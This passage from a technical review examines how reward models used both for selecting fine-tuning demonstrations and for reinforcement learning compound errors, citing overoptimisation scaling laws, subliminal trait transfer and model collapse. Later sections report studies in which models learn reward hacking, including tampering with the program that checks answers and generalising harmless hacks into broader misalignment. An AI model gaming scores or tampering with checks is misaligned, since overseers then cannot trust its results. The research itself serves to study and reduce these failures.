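Repeating the fine-tuning for three rounds on the 73 prompts, with new samples from the latest model in the second and third rounds, raised accuracy to 70.1%. This closed about 30% of the gap between the two methods (3.2 of 10.9 points). The estimate is rough because running the same test on another machine could change a score by up to 2.3 points. The remaining 70% reflects the combined effect of several differences, including GRPO's use of wrong answers, its 300 rounds of sampling and its higher learning rate.

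The experiment covers one synthetic task, one model with 4 billion parameters and three training runs for each condition. Its verifier was far more reliable than a learned reward model. The results don't show how large the gap would be in open-ended conversation, where better optimisation can also exploit the reward model's mistakes more effectively.

### When filtered fine-tuning comes close

Two papers from 2025 found much smaller differences. According to Chaudhry's summary, Xiong and colleagues reported in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that RAFT, which trains only on successful responses, was competitive with GRPO and PPO. They attributed most of GRPO's advantage to discarding prompts on which every response failed. Samineni and colleagues argued in *RL in Name Only?* that, under common modelling assumptions, GRPO reduces to repeated filtered supervised fine-tuning. Their fine-tuning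 version performed about as well as GRPO, but learned from both correct and incorrect responses.

The disagreement may come from how recent and varied the training data was. Both papers sampled from the current policy in every iteration, and Xiong and colleagues drew on about 860,000 problems. Chaudhry fine-tuned for several passes on the base model's answers to at most 100 problems. Together, the results are evidence against a single round of fine-tuning on a small sample from the base model, but they don't show how far a well-designed version with repeated rounds would fall short of reinforcement learning.

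More data can also help a single round of fine-tuning. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested whether its reasoning improved on other subjects. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those subjects from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did worse, but fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as in reinforcement learning, came close. It matched reinforcement learning when the researchers added 98,000 incorrect solutions, which made the total number of solutions the same.

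The model imitated those incorrect solutions instead of learning to avoid them. The incorrect solutions may have helped because a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain good steps. Hou and colleagues also used another model to label the solution methods in the data, and found that larger datasets covered more of the rare methods. Sampling one solution per problem will usually miss these, which supports the view that having too few samples hurts imitation.

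However, the demonstrations in this study came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning, from the larger Qwen3-14B, or from a mixture of the two. Training on the best mixture, 90% of which came from the first model, worked better than reinforcement learning. A model could therefore learn by imitation what reinforcement learning had produced, but in these experiments imitation did not produce it independently.

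Reinforcement learning with GRPO made Chaudhry's models reliable on problems they had previously solved only occasionally, but it did not enable them to solve new ones. With 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the base model solved 98% at least once, and the GRPO models solved between 95.7% and 96.7%. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop in the share of tasks solved at least once when tasks required a series of actions. In a simulated online shop, the pretrained Gemma-4-31B completed over 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, while the released assistant version completed 56%, although the assistant did better on a single attempt. The assistant's developers have not fully disclosed its training, so the drop could come from supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning.

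### Noisy scores

When scores contain random errors, the highest-scoring response tends to be one whose error raised its score. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters by comparing RAFT with RLOO. Both methods sampled two or four responses per prompt and used the same reward model, trained on human comparisons. GPT-4 judged the results against existing reference responses.

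| Method | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RAFT, four samples | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RAFT, two samples | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

RLOO was better in every matched comparison, though with four samples its lead in dialogue was under two points. PPO came last, the reverse of its position in AlpacaFarm. In dialogue, the LLaMA model trained with PPO averaged only 16.5 tokens per response, so that training run may have gone badly. Whether reinforcement learning beats fine-tuning on selected responses depends on the algorithm and on how well it is tuned.

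Ahmadian and colleagues then added random noise to each reward score. RAFT and RLOO both earned less reward as the noise increased, but RAFT lost far more at the two higher noise levels. Under RLOO, errors that average zero cancel out over many samples, so they make individual updates less reliable without changing the average update. RAFT trains on its chosen response at full strength even if noise gave that response the highest score, and with enough noise the choice is almost random.

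RAFT was less affected by noise than PPO in Dong and colleagues' tests, but some of that noise shifted the scores of all responses to a prompt equally. Such shifts don't affect RLOO either, because they cancel when it subtracts the average score of the other responses.

RAFT was also more sensitive to the KL penalty, which this version of RAFT subtracted from the reward before ranking the responses. With a strong penalty, RAFT got less reward than RLOO and still moved further from the reference policy. This is likely because the penalty can change which response ranks first but not how strongly the model imitates it.

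### What reinforcement learning needs from the supervised stage

Most of the gain in AlpacaFarm came from supervised fine-tuning, which raised LLaMA's win rate in human evaluation from 6.5% to 44.3%. PPO added another 10.8 points. In ALMoST, the final model also beat the supervised one in GPT-4's evaluation, so reinforcement learning improved on a policy that had already learned from selected demonstrations.

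Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the policy writes. If a good response has a probability of one in 10,000, a batch of 512 samples will usually contain none. If fine-tuning raises that probability to one in 100, a batch of that size will contain about five. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that updates also vary less than they would from a random start, because pretraining and supervised fine-tuning concentrate probability on a few plausible tokens at each step. In their experiments, PPO's limit on the size of updates affected less than 5% of the loss, and removing it did no harm.

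The supervised model's samples are also useful for training the reward model. In AlpacaFarm, the supervised model wrote the responses that crowdworkers compared, so the reward model learned to judge the kind of text PPO would produce at first. ALMoST instead compared responses from prompted versions of LLaMA, generated before the supervised policy existed.

A pretrained model can sometimes produce good enough samples for reinforcement learning without fine-tuning. Chaudhry started GRPO directly from the base model, which already answered 42.5% of the test problems correctly when sampled. Skipping fine-tuning is harder in open-ended conversation, where a pretrained model may continue a question with more questions.

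The supervised model is usually both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the reference policy for its KL penalty. If a reward model chose the demonstrations, the KL penalty excludes the shift selection already caused. A model that had perfectly learned its own best-of-4 distribution would begin reinforcement learning with a measured divergence of zero, despite being up to 0.64 nats from the model before fine-tuning.

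### Accurate scores and useful scores

Best-of-N selection uses only the reward model's ranking of the responses, while reinforcement learning also uses the size of the differences between their scores. If four responses scored 0.09, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.03 instead of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, the same response would be selected. But RLOO's weights would be ten times smaller, and with the same settings the policy would learn more slowly.

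Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this point. The important quantity is the reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among responses that the current policy is likely to write. They show that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)]\big]\right)^{-1/3}$$

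with the variance measured at the start of training. Dividing every score by ten divides the variance by 100 and raises this minimum by a factor of about 4.6. Multiplying the scores again would undo the effect, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A reward model can still have low variance on that scale if it separates responses the policy never writes and gives nearly equal scores to those it does.

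They tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, using an existing reward model as the measure of true quality. One of the reward models they trained against ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.111. Five others ranked between 59% and 66% of the policy's own responses correctly, with variances from 0.314 to 0.630. True quality rose more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with the less accurate ones.

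For a short time, an imperfect reward model worked better than training directly on the measure of true quality, whose variance was 0.256. The advantage faded with longer training, because quality stopped rising sooner with the imperfect model and sometimes fell. After one pass over the prompts, the correlation with the rise in true quality was 0.83 for reward variance, 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy, and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative value partly reflects the unusual reward model in the test, and Razin and colleagues do not conclude that accuracy is harmful. They prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N selection.

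Under this theory, using the same reward model for selection and reinforcement learning makes the reinforcement learning slower, because selection removes some of the score differences it would use. If scores follow a normal distribution and a model exactly reproduces its own best-of-4 distribution, the variance of its scores falls by about half and the minimum training time rises by about 27%. The increase is modest for small N, and it would be smaller for a model that imitates selection imperfectly.

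In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference between the two uses on a larger scale. Their benchmark mostly tests whether a reward model can find the one correct response among four. They scored 113 reward models on it, then had each choose among 16 responses to each question in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses.

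The benchmark predicted the results of PPO much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT, with 17 reward models. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to policies of similar quality. Some reward models with high scores produced much worse policies. These had usually started from a different model than the policy, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct, or had been trained on different prompts. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not close the gap.

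A team that needs a reward model only to choose demonstrations can therefore rely fairly heavily on such a benchmark. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues recommend applying a good reward model's training recipe to one's own starting model instead of using the finished reward model. ALMoST followed the same principle by starting both its reward model and its policy from LLaMA-7B.

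## How errors in the reward model carry through both stages

A reward model's errors do more damage when they follow a pattern. If the model overrates one response by chance, that response may end up among the demonstrations, but the policy learns nothing general from the mistake. A systematic error, such as overrating long answers, pushes the policy in the same direction during both training on demonstrations and reinforcement learning.

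### Random and systematic error

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give a formula for the cost of random error. Suppose a response's score $\hat{X}$ is its true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow normal distributions. The expected quality of a response that scores $\hat{x}$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

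If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of a response's advantage in score is real, so a response that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better than average. This fraction is the square of the correlation between score and quality. For ALMoST's reward model, the correlation estimated earlier was 0.46, so only about a fifth of the advantage would be real. This random error wastes much of the effort spent on selection, but a higher score always means higher expected quality.

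Now suppose that the reward model has no random error but adds half a point for each standard deviation of length, and that length is unrelated to quality. If quality has a standard deviation of one point, best-of-4 selection raises it by 0.92 standard deviations instead of 1.03. Random noise with the same variance would reduce the gain by the same amount. But the length bias also makes the selected responses 0.46 standard deviations longer on average, and fine-tuning on thousands of them trains the policy to write longer responses.

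Real reward models usually learn to favour length because longer answers in their training data are often better. Gao and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may reward length itself, even though padding an answer does not make it more informative. Alternatively, longer answers may be better within the range of lengths in the training data, but not beyond it. Gao and colleagues had seen policies in the InstructGPT setting write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

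In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) group length with formatting, politeness and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). They explain that a single score has to represent many criteria, and that these surface features are easy to detect and easier to produce than better reasoning. They add that a reward model trained on an AI judge's labels has the same blind spots as the judge. A reward model trained on labels from a rule, like ALMoST's with its length filter, can similarly learn any mistake the rule makes consistently.

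### Using the same reward model twice

A short derivation shows how the two stages combine. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model and $r$ the reward model's score. Treat selection followed by fine-tuning as a step that multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/a}$ and rescales, where a smaller $a$ means stronger selection:

$$\pi_1(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/a}$$

Reinforcement learning starts from $\pi_1$, with a KL penalty of strength $b$ measured from $\pi_1$. The policy that maximises this objective is

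$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/b} \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)\left(\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}\right)}$$

This is also the policy that a single run of reinforcement learning from the original model would produce with a penalty $c$, where

$$\frac{1}{c} = \frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b}$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, $1/c = 3$, so $c = 1/3$. The developers set a penalty of 0.5 but get the result that a penalty of about 0.33 would have given without selection.

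The hidden distance can be larger than the change in penalty suggests. If the original model's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and selection raises the average score by 1 point, the policy moves 0.5 nats. (Best-of-4 selection, perfectly learned, raises the average by 1.03.) If reinforcement learning then adds another 2 points, it moves the policy 2 nats from $\pi_1$. The final policy is 4.5 nats from the original model, but the KL penalty measures only 2. The total exceeds the sum of the two divergences because reinforcement learning pushes the policy further in the same direction, toward responses that were already rare under the original model. If part of the score is a length bias like the one above, average length rises by 0.5 standard deviations in the first stage and by another 1.0 in the second.

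Repeated best-of-N selection, as in *BOND*, gives a similar result without the exponential formula. If each round matched best-of-16 exactly, two rounds would equal best-of-256, which is 4.55 nats from the original model but only 1.84 nats from the model produced by the first round.

The derivation is idealised. Fine-tuning keeps only part of the effect of selection, as AlpacaFarm's results suggest, and PPO usually stops before it reaches the best possible policy. Selection is not exactly an exponential reweighting, although it can come very close. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) draw a number from a Poisson distribution, add one, generate that many candidates, and keep the one with the highest score. When scores are uniformly distributed, the result differs from the ideal reweighting by less than 0.01 nats of KL divergence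 at the same average score.

The formula also implies that selection matters less when the penalty in reinforcement learning is weak. ALMoST used $b = 0.05$. If its scores had a standard deviation of about 1, best-of-4 selection would have raised $1/c$ only from 20 to 21. With a penalty this weak, the stopping point matters more than the penalty, and a run that starts from a selected policy begins closer to the point where quality peaks.

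A team that knew the strength of its selection could correct for it. With $a = 1$, a penalty of 1 in reinforcement learning would give the intended overall penalty of 0.5. A team could also measure the KL divergence from a model fine-tuned on unselected responses, like the one Kim and colleagues trained for their ablation.

### How true quality rises and falls

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of overoptimisation. Tracking true quality through many training runs would have taken a very large number of human labels, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which the team used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

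In most cases the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score well, one for best-of-N selection and one for reinforcement learning with PPO:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, while the reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

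The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and the formula correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. A larger policy gained less from the same reward model but reached its peak at nearly the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-N selection did for the same change in gold score, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised. The two methods looked more alike when their gold scores were plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score. For a pipeline that uses both, this suggests tracking the reward model's average score from the original model through to the final policy, instead of relying only on the KL divergence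 in the last stage.

The KL penalty did little to prevent overoptimisation. At a given KL divergence, a policy trained with the penalty had a higher proxy score than an unpenalised policy, but no better gold score. The penalty only made training settle earlier, as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues note that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Their initial policies had learned from human demonstrations, so the curves show the effect of using a reward model only once. The curves also don't measure any difference between the gold score and what people want. If human raters favour long answers, a reward model that perfectly matched their labels would still have a length bias.

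Training directly on comparisons does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall in the quality of summaries, as judged by GPT-4, with DPO and two related methods. With a weak KL constraint, the policies performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

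### What a small set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made reward models more robust, but no simple formula fitted the trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as much data helped substantially, but training four times on the same data was no better than training on it once.

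Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a formula in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed KL divergence in nats, the best achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

A small $K$ keeps the policy from moving far enough to use all the information in the comparisons, while a large $K$ lets it move farther than that information can guide it.

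Their model treats choosing a response as picking from a list of random numbers, using only comparisons between some of them to judge which are large. The comparisons give no information about a number that appears in none of them, and $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ numbers. The expected maximum of $2M$ normal variables grows with the square root of the logarithm of $M$. Aouad and colleagues prove that a limit of this form applies to any method of learning from the comparisons, and that a well-chosen set of comparisons comes within a constant factor of it.

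The test of the formula used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for very slow growth than for the square root. The pattern also held when random noise flipped about a third of the labels.

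This is encouraging for small synthetic datasets. ALMoST had 13,687 comparisons, well above the threshold Gao and colleagues found. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only about 11%.

A small dataset also supports only a limited amount of optimisation. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting $K$ close to $\log(pM)$, where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that could be relevant to a given prompt. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset. If it were 1%, ALMoST's comparisons would support about 4.9 nats, and if it were 0.1%, about 2.6. The policy in the worked example had moved 4.5 nats from the original model, although the KL divergence in its penalty was only 2 nats. That would put it close to the first limit and well past the second.

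The noise in these experiments was random, so errors tended to cancel as the data grew. Labels from a rule of thumb can be wrong in the same direction every time, and with more of them the reward model would only learn the rule's mistakes more accurately. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold score to find the best N for each proxy, which a developer without a gold standard cannot do. They did not test human preferences or train any policies.

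### Traits that pass through filtered data

People can notice a bias towards length or flattery by reading the demonstrations, but research on subliminal learning suggests that some traits can pass from one model to another without being visible in the data. Cloud and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2025, told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the rest. That copy often named the same animal as its favourite.

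Researchers disagree about how easily this happens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small addition to them. The effect was strongest at a middling rank, which controls the size of the addition, and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given before a conversation. One model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

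In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) show that part of this result came from using the same learning rate at every rank. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. With 25,800 number sequences, a student named cats as its favourite 87% of the time after rank-1 training and 3% of the time after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly with 500,000 different sequences, so the effect is not limited to LoRA, although full fine-tuning needs much more data.

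Feng and colleagues also found that constraints that keep a student close to its starting point, such as a KL penalty, strengthened the transfer of a hidden trait, although they might be expected to block it. In one experiment, students trained with DPO on comparisons chosen from an existing dataset for how well they fitted a fondness for owls. Raising DPO's KL penalty from 0.04 to 0.16 made the students mention owls more. Feng and colleagues suggest that constraints favour simple changes to a model, and that a liking for an animal is one of the simplest changes that fits the data. They mostly studied preferences of this kind, and it is unclear whether more complex behaviour follows the same pattern.

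That experiment is closer to reward-model selection than the original one, because the teacher chose the data but did not write it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used the same selection method with more worrying traits. A small teacher model picked 25,000 comparisons out of 740,000, and training on them made several student models more sycophantic or misaligned than training on a random subset did. The paper's detection method, which searches for a text description of what models learn from the data, identified the traits.

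The experiment most like ALMoST is in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, where Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student write five number sequences for each prompt. A judge with a system prompt about loving an animal then picked the best and worst. Both models were copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge scored each sequence by how much its log-probability rose when the system prompt was about the animal instead of neutral. The team trained students on the judge's choices by supervised fine-tuning, by DPO, or by one after the other, and trained a second set of students with best and worst swapped. The table shows the difference in preference for the animal between the two sets, so a larger number means the judge's bias had a stronger effect.

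| Animal | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 13.34 | 6.57 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 13.24 | 12.13 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.36 | 4.48 |

Selection alone had a small effect on the fine-tuned students' preferences. Adding DPO with the same judge increased the effect for all three animals, as the derivation would predict. But for cats and lions, DPO alone had a larger effect than both stages together, which the derivation would not predict. The DPO runs used up to 30,000 examples and the supervised runs up to 10,000, which confounds the comparison. DPO also trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, while PPO keeps sampling from the changing policy.

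When the judge instead had to state which of two sequences it preferred, its system prompt no longer moved the students' preferences in the intended direction. The hidden signal was therefore much weaker in the judge's explicit choices than in its internal probabilities. A reward model also produces its score internally, without stating a judgement, but nobody has tested whether an ordinary reward model passes on hidden traits this way.

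### What demonstrations of reward hacking teach

Reward hacking is earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. A response chosen because it is padded or flattering is a mild example, and a flawed reward model can choose many such responses as demonstrations. Training on them might teach the policy only to pad and flatter, or it might teach the policy to pursue high scores instead of doing the task.

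Taylor, Chua and colleagues tested this in *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* (2025). They built a dataset of 1,073 short dialogues in which the user sets a task and says how the answer will be assessed, for example by whether it contains polite phrases. The assistant then gives a poor answer that scores well. All the tasks were low-stakes, and the team filtered out lies and dangerous advice. Models fine-tuned on the dialogues went on to exploit other kinds of measures, and some also became misaligned in unrelated ways.

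These dialogues are more explicit than anything in ALMoST, because the user names the measure and the assistant plainly games it. In demonstrations selected by a reward model, a padded answer appears without any mention of a score. The results show that supervised fine-tuning can teach a general habit of reward hacking, but they are weak evidence that training on such demonstrations does so.

A model may need only a few bad demonstrations to learn to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used arithmetic puzzles in which a model could either find the solution or tamper with the program that checked it. Models learned to tamper during supervised fine-tuning when as little as 1% of the demonstrations contained tampering. The model family also matters. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, GPT-OSS models carried reward hacking from one coding problem to another much more readily than Qwen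 3 models did.

A model might learn to hack even from data with every hack removed. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues had a model solve coding problems with a system prompt that encouraged hacking. They discarded every solution that hacked the tests, then fine-tuned the model on the rest without the prompt. GPT-4o hacked more often after this training. The likely cause is the reasoning that came with the solutions, since about a third of it expressed an intention to pass the tests. The same kind of training reduced the rate of hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often.

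ALMoST similarly trained its student without the Faithful prompt that had shaped the demonstrations. This was intentional because the prompt showed good behaviour, but it means the demonstrations can pass on more of the prompt's influence than the filter checks for.

Reinforcement learning can also teach reward hacking directly. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) confirmed earlier findings that models that learned to hack during reinforcement learning became more misaligned on other tests. Making the training tasks harder to exploit reduced the effect, as did telling the model in its training prompts that hacking was acceptable.

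### Ensembles, length controls and early stopping

Several reward models are harder to fool than one if they make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. They used the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

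$$R(x,y) = \bar{r}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(x,y) - \bar{r}(x,y)\big)^2$$

where $r_i$ is the score from the $i$-th of $k$ reward models, $\bar{r}$ is the average and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose all five models give response A a score of 2, while one gives response B a 7 and the others give it a 1. B wins on average score, 2.2 to 2. A wins on lowest score, 2 to 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, A also wins under the disagreement penalty, because B's score falls to −0.68.

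Coste and colleagues used a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, but flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-N selection, taking the lowest score from several reward models or penalising disagreement among them prevented overoptimisation up to N = 12,500, and final quality was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. Averaging the scores alone did not prevent overoptimisation when labels were noisy. With PPO, the first two methods still needed a KL penalty, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced quality.

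However, all five models learned from the same labels. If the labels favour length, every model will probably overrate long answers, leaving no disagreement to penalise. Ensembles should therefore help most with random errors, the kind Coste and colleagues added, and least with systematic errors from a labelling rule.

Penalising length directly has had mixed results. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO, which changed how quality varied with KL divergence. The policy still overoptimised, however, and under a tight KL constraint it did worse than the uncorrected policy. They also found that length explained more of the change in smaller models and in models kept closer to their starting point. Mild optimisation with a weak model may therefore amplify length more than other qualities, which is a concern for a 7-billion-parameter recipe that selects the best of four responses.

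A more general approach is to remove irrelevant features from the reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that compresses each response into a representation that keeps what predicts the preference label and discards as much else as possible. This can remove features that the reward model picked up by accident. But if the labels themselves favour long answers, length predicts the label, so the compression will tend to keep it.

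Miao and colleagues also use this representation to decide when to stop training. They found that hacked responses lie far from the supervised model's responses, so they track the proportion of outliers and treat a rise as a warning. Like the KL penalty, this measure uses the supervised model as its reference. If selection has already made that model's answers too long, long answers will look normal.

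Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality in best-of-N selection either moves steadily in one direction as N grows or reverses direction exactly once. This makes early stopping easier, because a developer who has both reward scores and trustworthy quality scores for a sample of responses can search for the turning point. Human raters are the obvious source of the quality scores. Around 400 comparisons would give a win rate with a standard error of 2.5 points, precise enough to detect a fall from 55% to 45%. Checking once after selection and again after reinforcement learning would show which stage caused the fall.

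Developers can also use fresh labels to retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a run of reinforcement learning into $k$ equal parts, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$. This assumes that the constants stay the same for each new reward model, and it excludes any gain from reducing random error. In ALMoST, the natural time to retrain would be between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But ALMoST's rule of thumb cannot rank two responses from the same policy, so people or an AI judge would have to label them.

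### A different reward model for each stage

If one reward model selects the demonstrations and another supplies the reward, their random errors partly cancel. In the worked example with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, true quality receives a total weight of 3 either way. If a single reward model does both, its errors also have a weight of 3. If two models have independent and equally large errors, the combined weight of those errors is $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2}$, or 2.24, about a quarter less. A bias that both models share still has a weight of 3.

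The two reward models therefore need labels from different sources, since changing only the random seed would achieve little. Kim and colleagues could have used their StackExchange reward model for one of the stages, but it had already filtered the synthetic comparisons, so its errors may have entered the main reward model instead of offsetting that model's errors. Malik and colleagues found that PPO sometimes gave much worse results when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, so the reward model less closely related to the policy might be better used for selection.

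No experiment has yet measured how much harm comes from using the same reward model in both stages. Kim and colleagues used one reward model throughout, without a two-model version for comparison. Gao and colleagues started from human demonstrations. Magistrali and colleagues came closest, but they studied hidden preferences for animals and used DPO instead of PPO. A direct test would train one set of policies with the same reward model in both stages and another set with two different but equally accurate reward models, one for each stage. It would then compare the policies' true quality at the same distance from the original model.

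## Repeated rounds of training on selected output

Developers can repeat selection and fine-tuning, as in RAFT, ReST and ALMA, which used a limited number of rounds. Over more rounds, models trained on unselected model output lose variety and often accuracy. Selection can prevent the loss of accuracy, but each round also moves the model closer to the outputs that the reward model or verifier scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

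### Model collapse

The decline without selection is known as model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how models gradually lose information about the original data when each generation trains on the previous generation's output. Rare outputs disappear first. Later generations produce text or images that hardly resemble the original data, often with much less variety.

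The main cause is finite sampling. Suppose 1% of a model's responses are of some unusual kind, and the next model trains on 100 of its responses. The sample has a 37% chance of containing none of the unusual ones. A model that fits this sample exactly will never produce them, and neither will its successors. Because such losses are permanent, only one kind of response remains after enough generations.

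Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They split a set of Wikipedia articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had a fine-tuned model write a continuation of every block, and trained the next model on those continuations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts held-out text better. The first model, trained on real text, scored 34. Later generations trained without any real text scored 20 to 28 points worse. When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the loss was minor, although these models also trained for twice as many passes. The models wrote with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so this may have removed some of the rare text.

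The most pessimistic theoretical results assume that new output replaces all earlier data in every generation. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports in its review that variety then shrinks towards zero, however large the model is. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions of collapse in the literature, some of which conflict, and argues that the popular belief in inevitable catastrophe rests on a misreading of the evidence. Selection can raise quality while reducing variety, so whether the result counts as collapse can depend on the definition.

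### Higher reward, less variety

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues worked out how selection affects such a loop. They started from image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four versions of a picture and lets the user choose one to enlarge. The chosen pictures end up in datasets that later models train on.

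In their model, a generator produces K candidates, and a person or reward model picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. The next generator learns the distribution of the chosen candidates exactly. When K is large, this gives

$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\,\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

After $t$ rounds, training has multiplied the original probabilities by $e^{t\,r}$ and rescaled them. Reinforcement learning from the original model with a KL penalty of $\beta = 1/t$ has this distribution as its optimum, so twenty rounds correspond to a penalty of 0.05, the value ALMoST used.

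Suppose a policy gives brief, detailed or padded answers, whose true quality is 0, 1 and 0.2. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 1.5, so its only mistake is to overrate padded answers. In each round, each type's share of the output is multiplied by the exponential of its score (1, 2.72 or 4.48), and the shares are then rescaled to sum to 1.

| Round | Brief | Detailed | Padded | Average reward | Average quality |
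|---|---|---|---|---|---|
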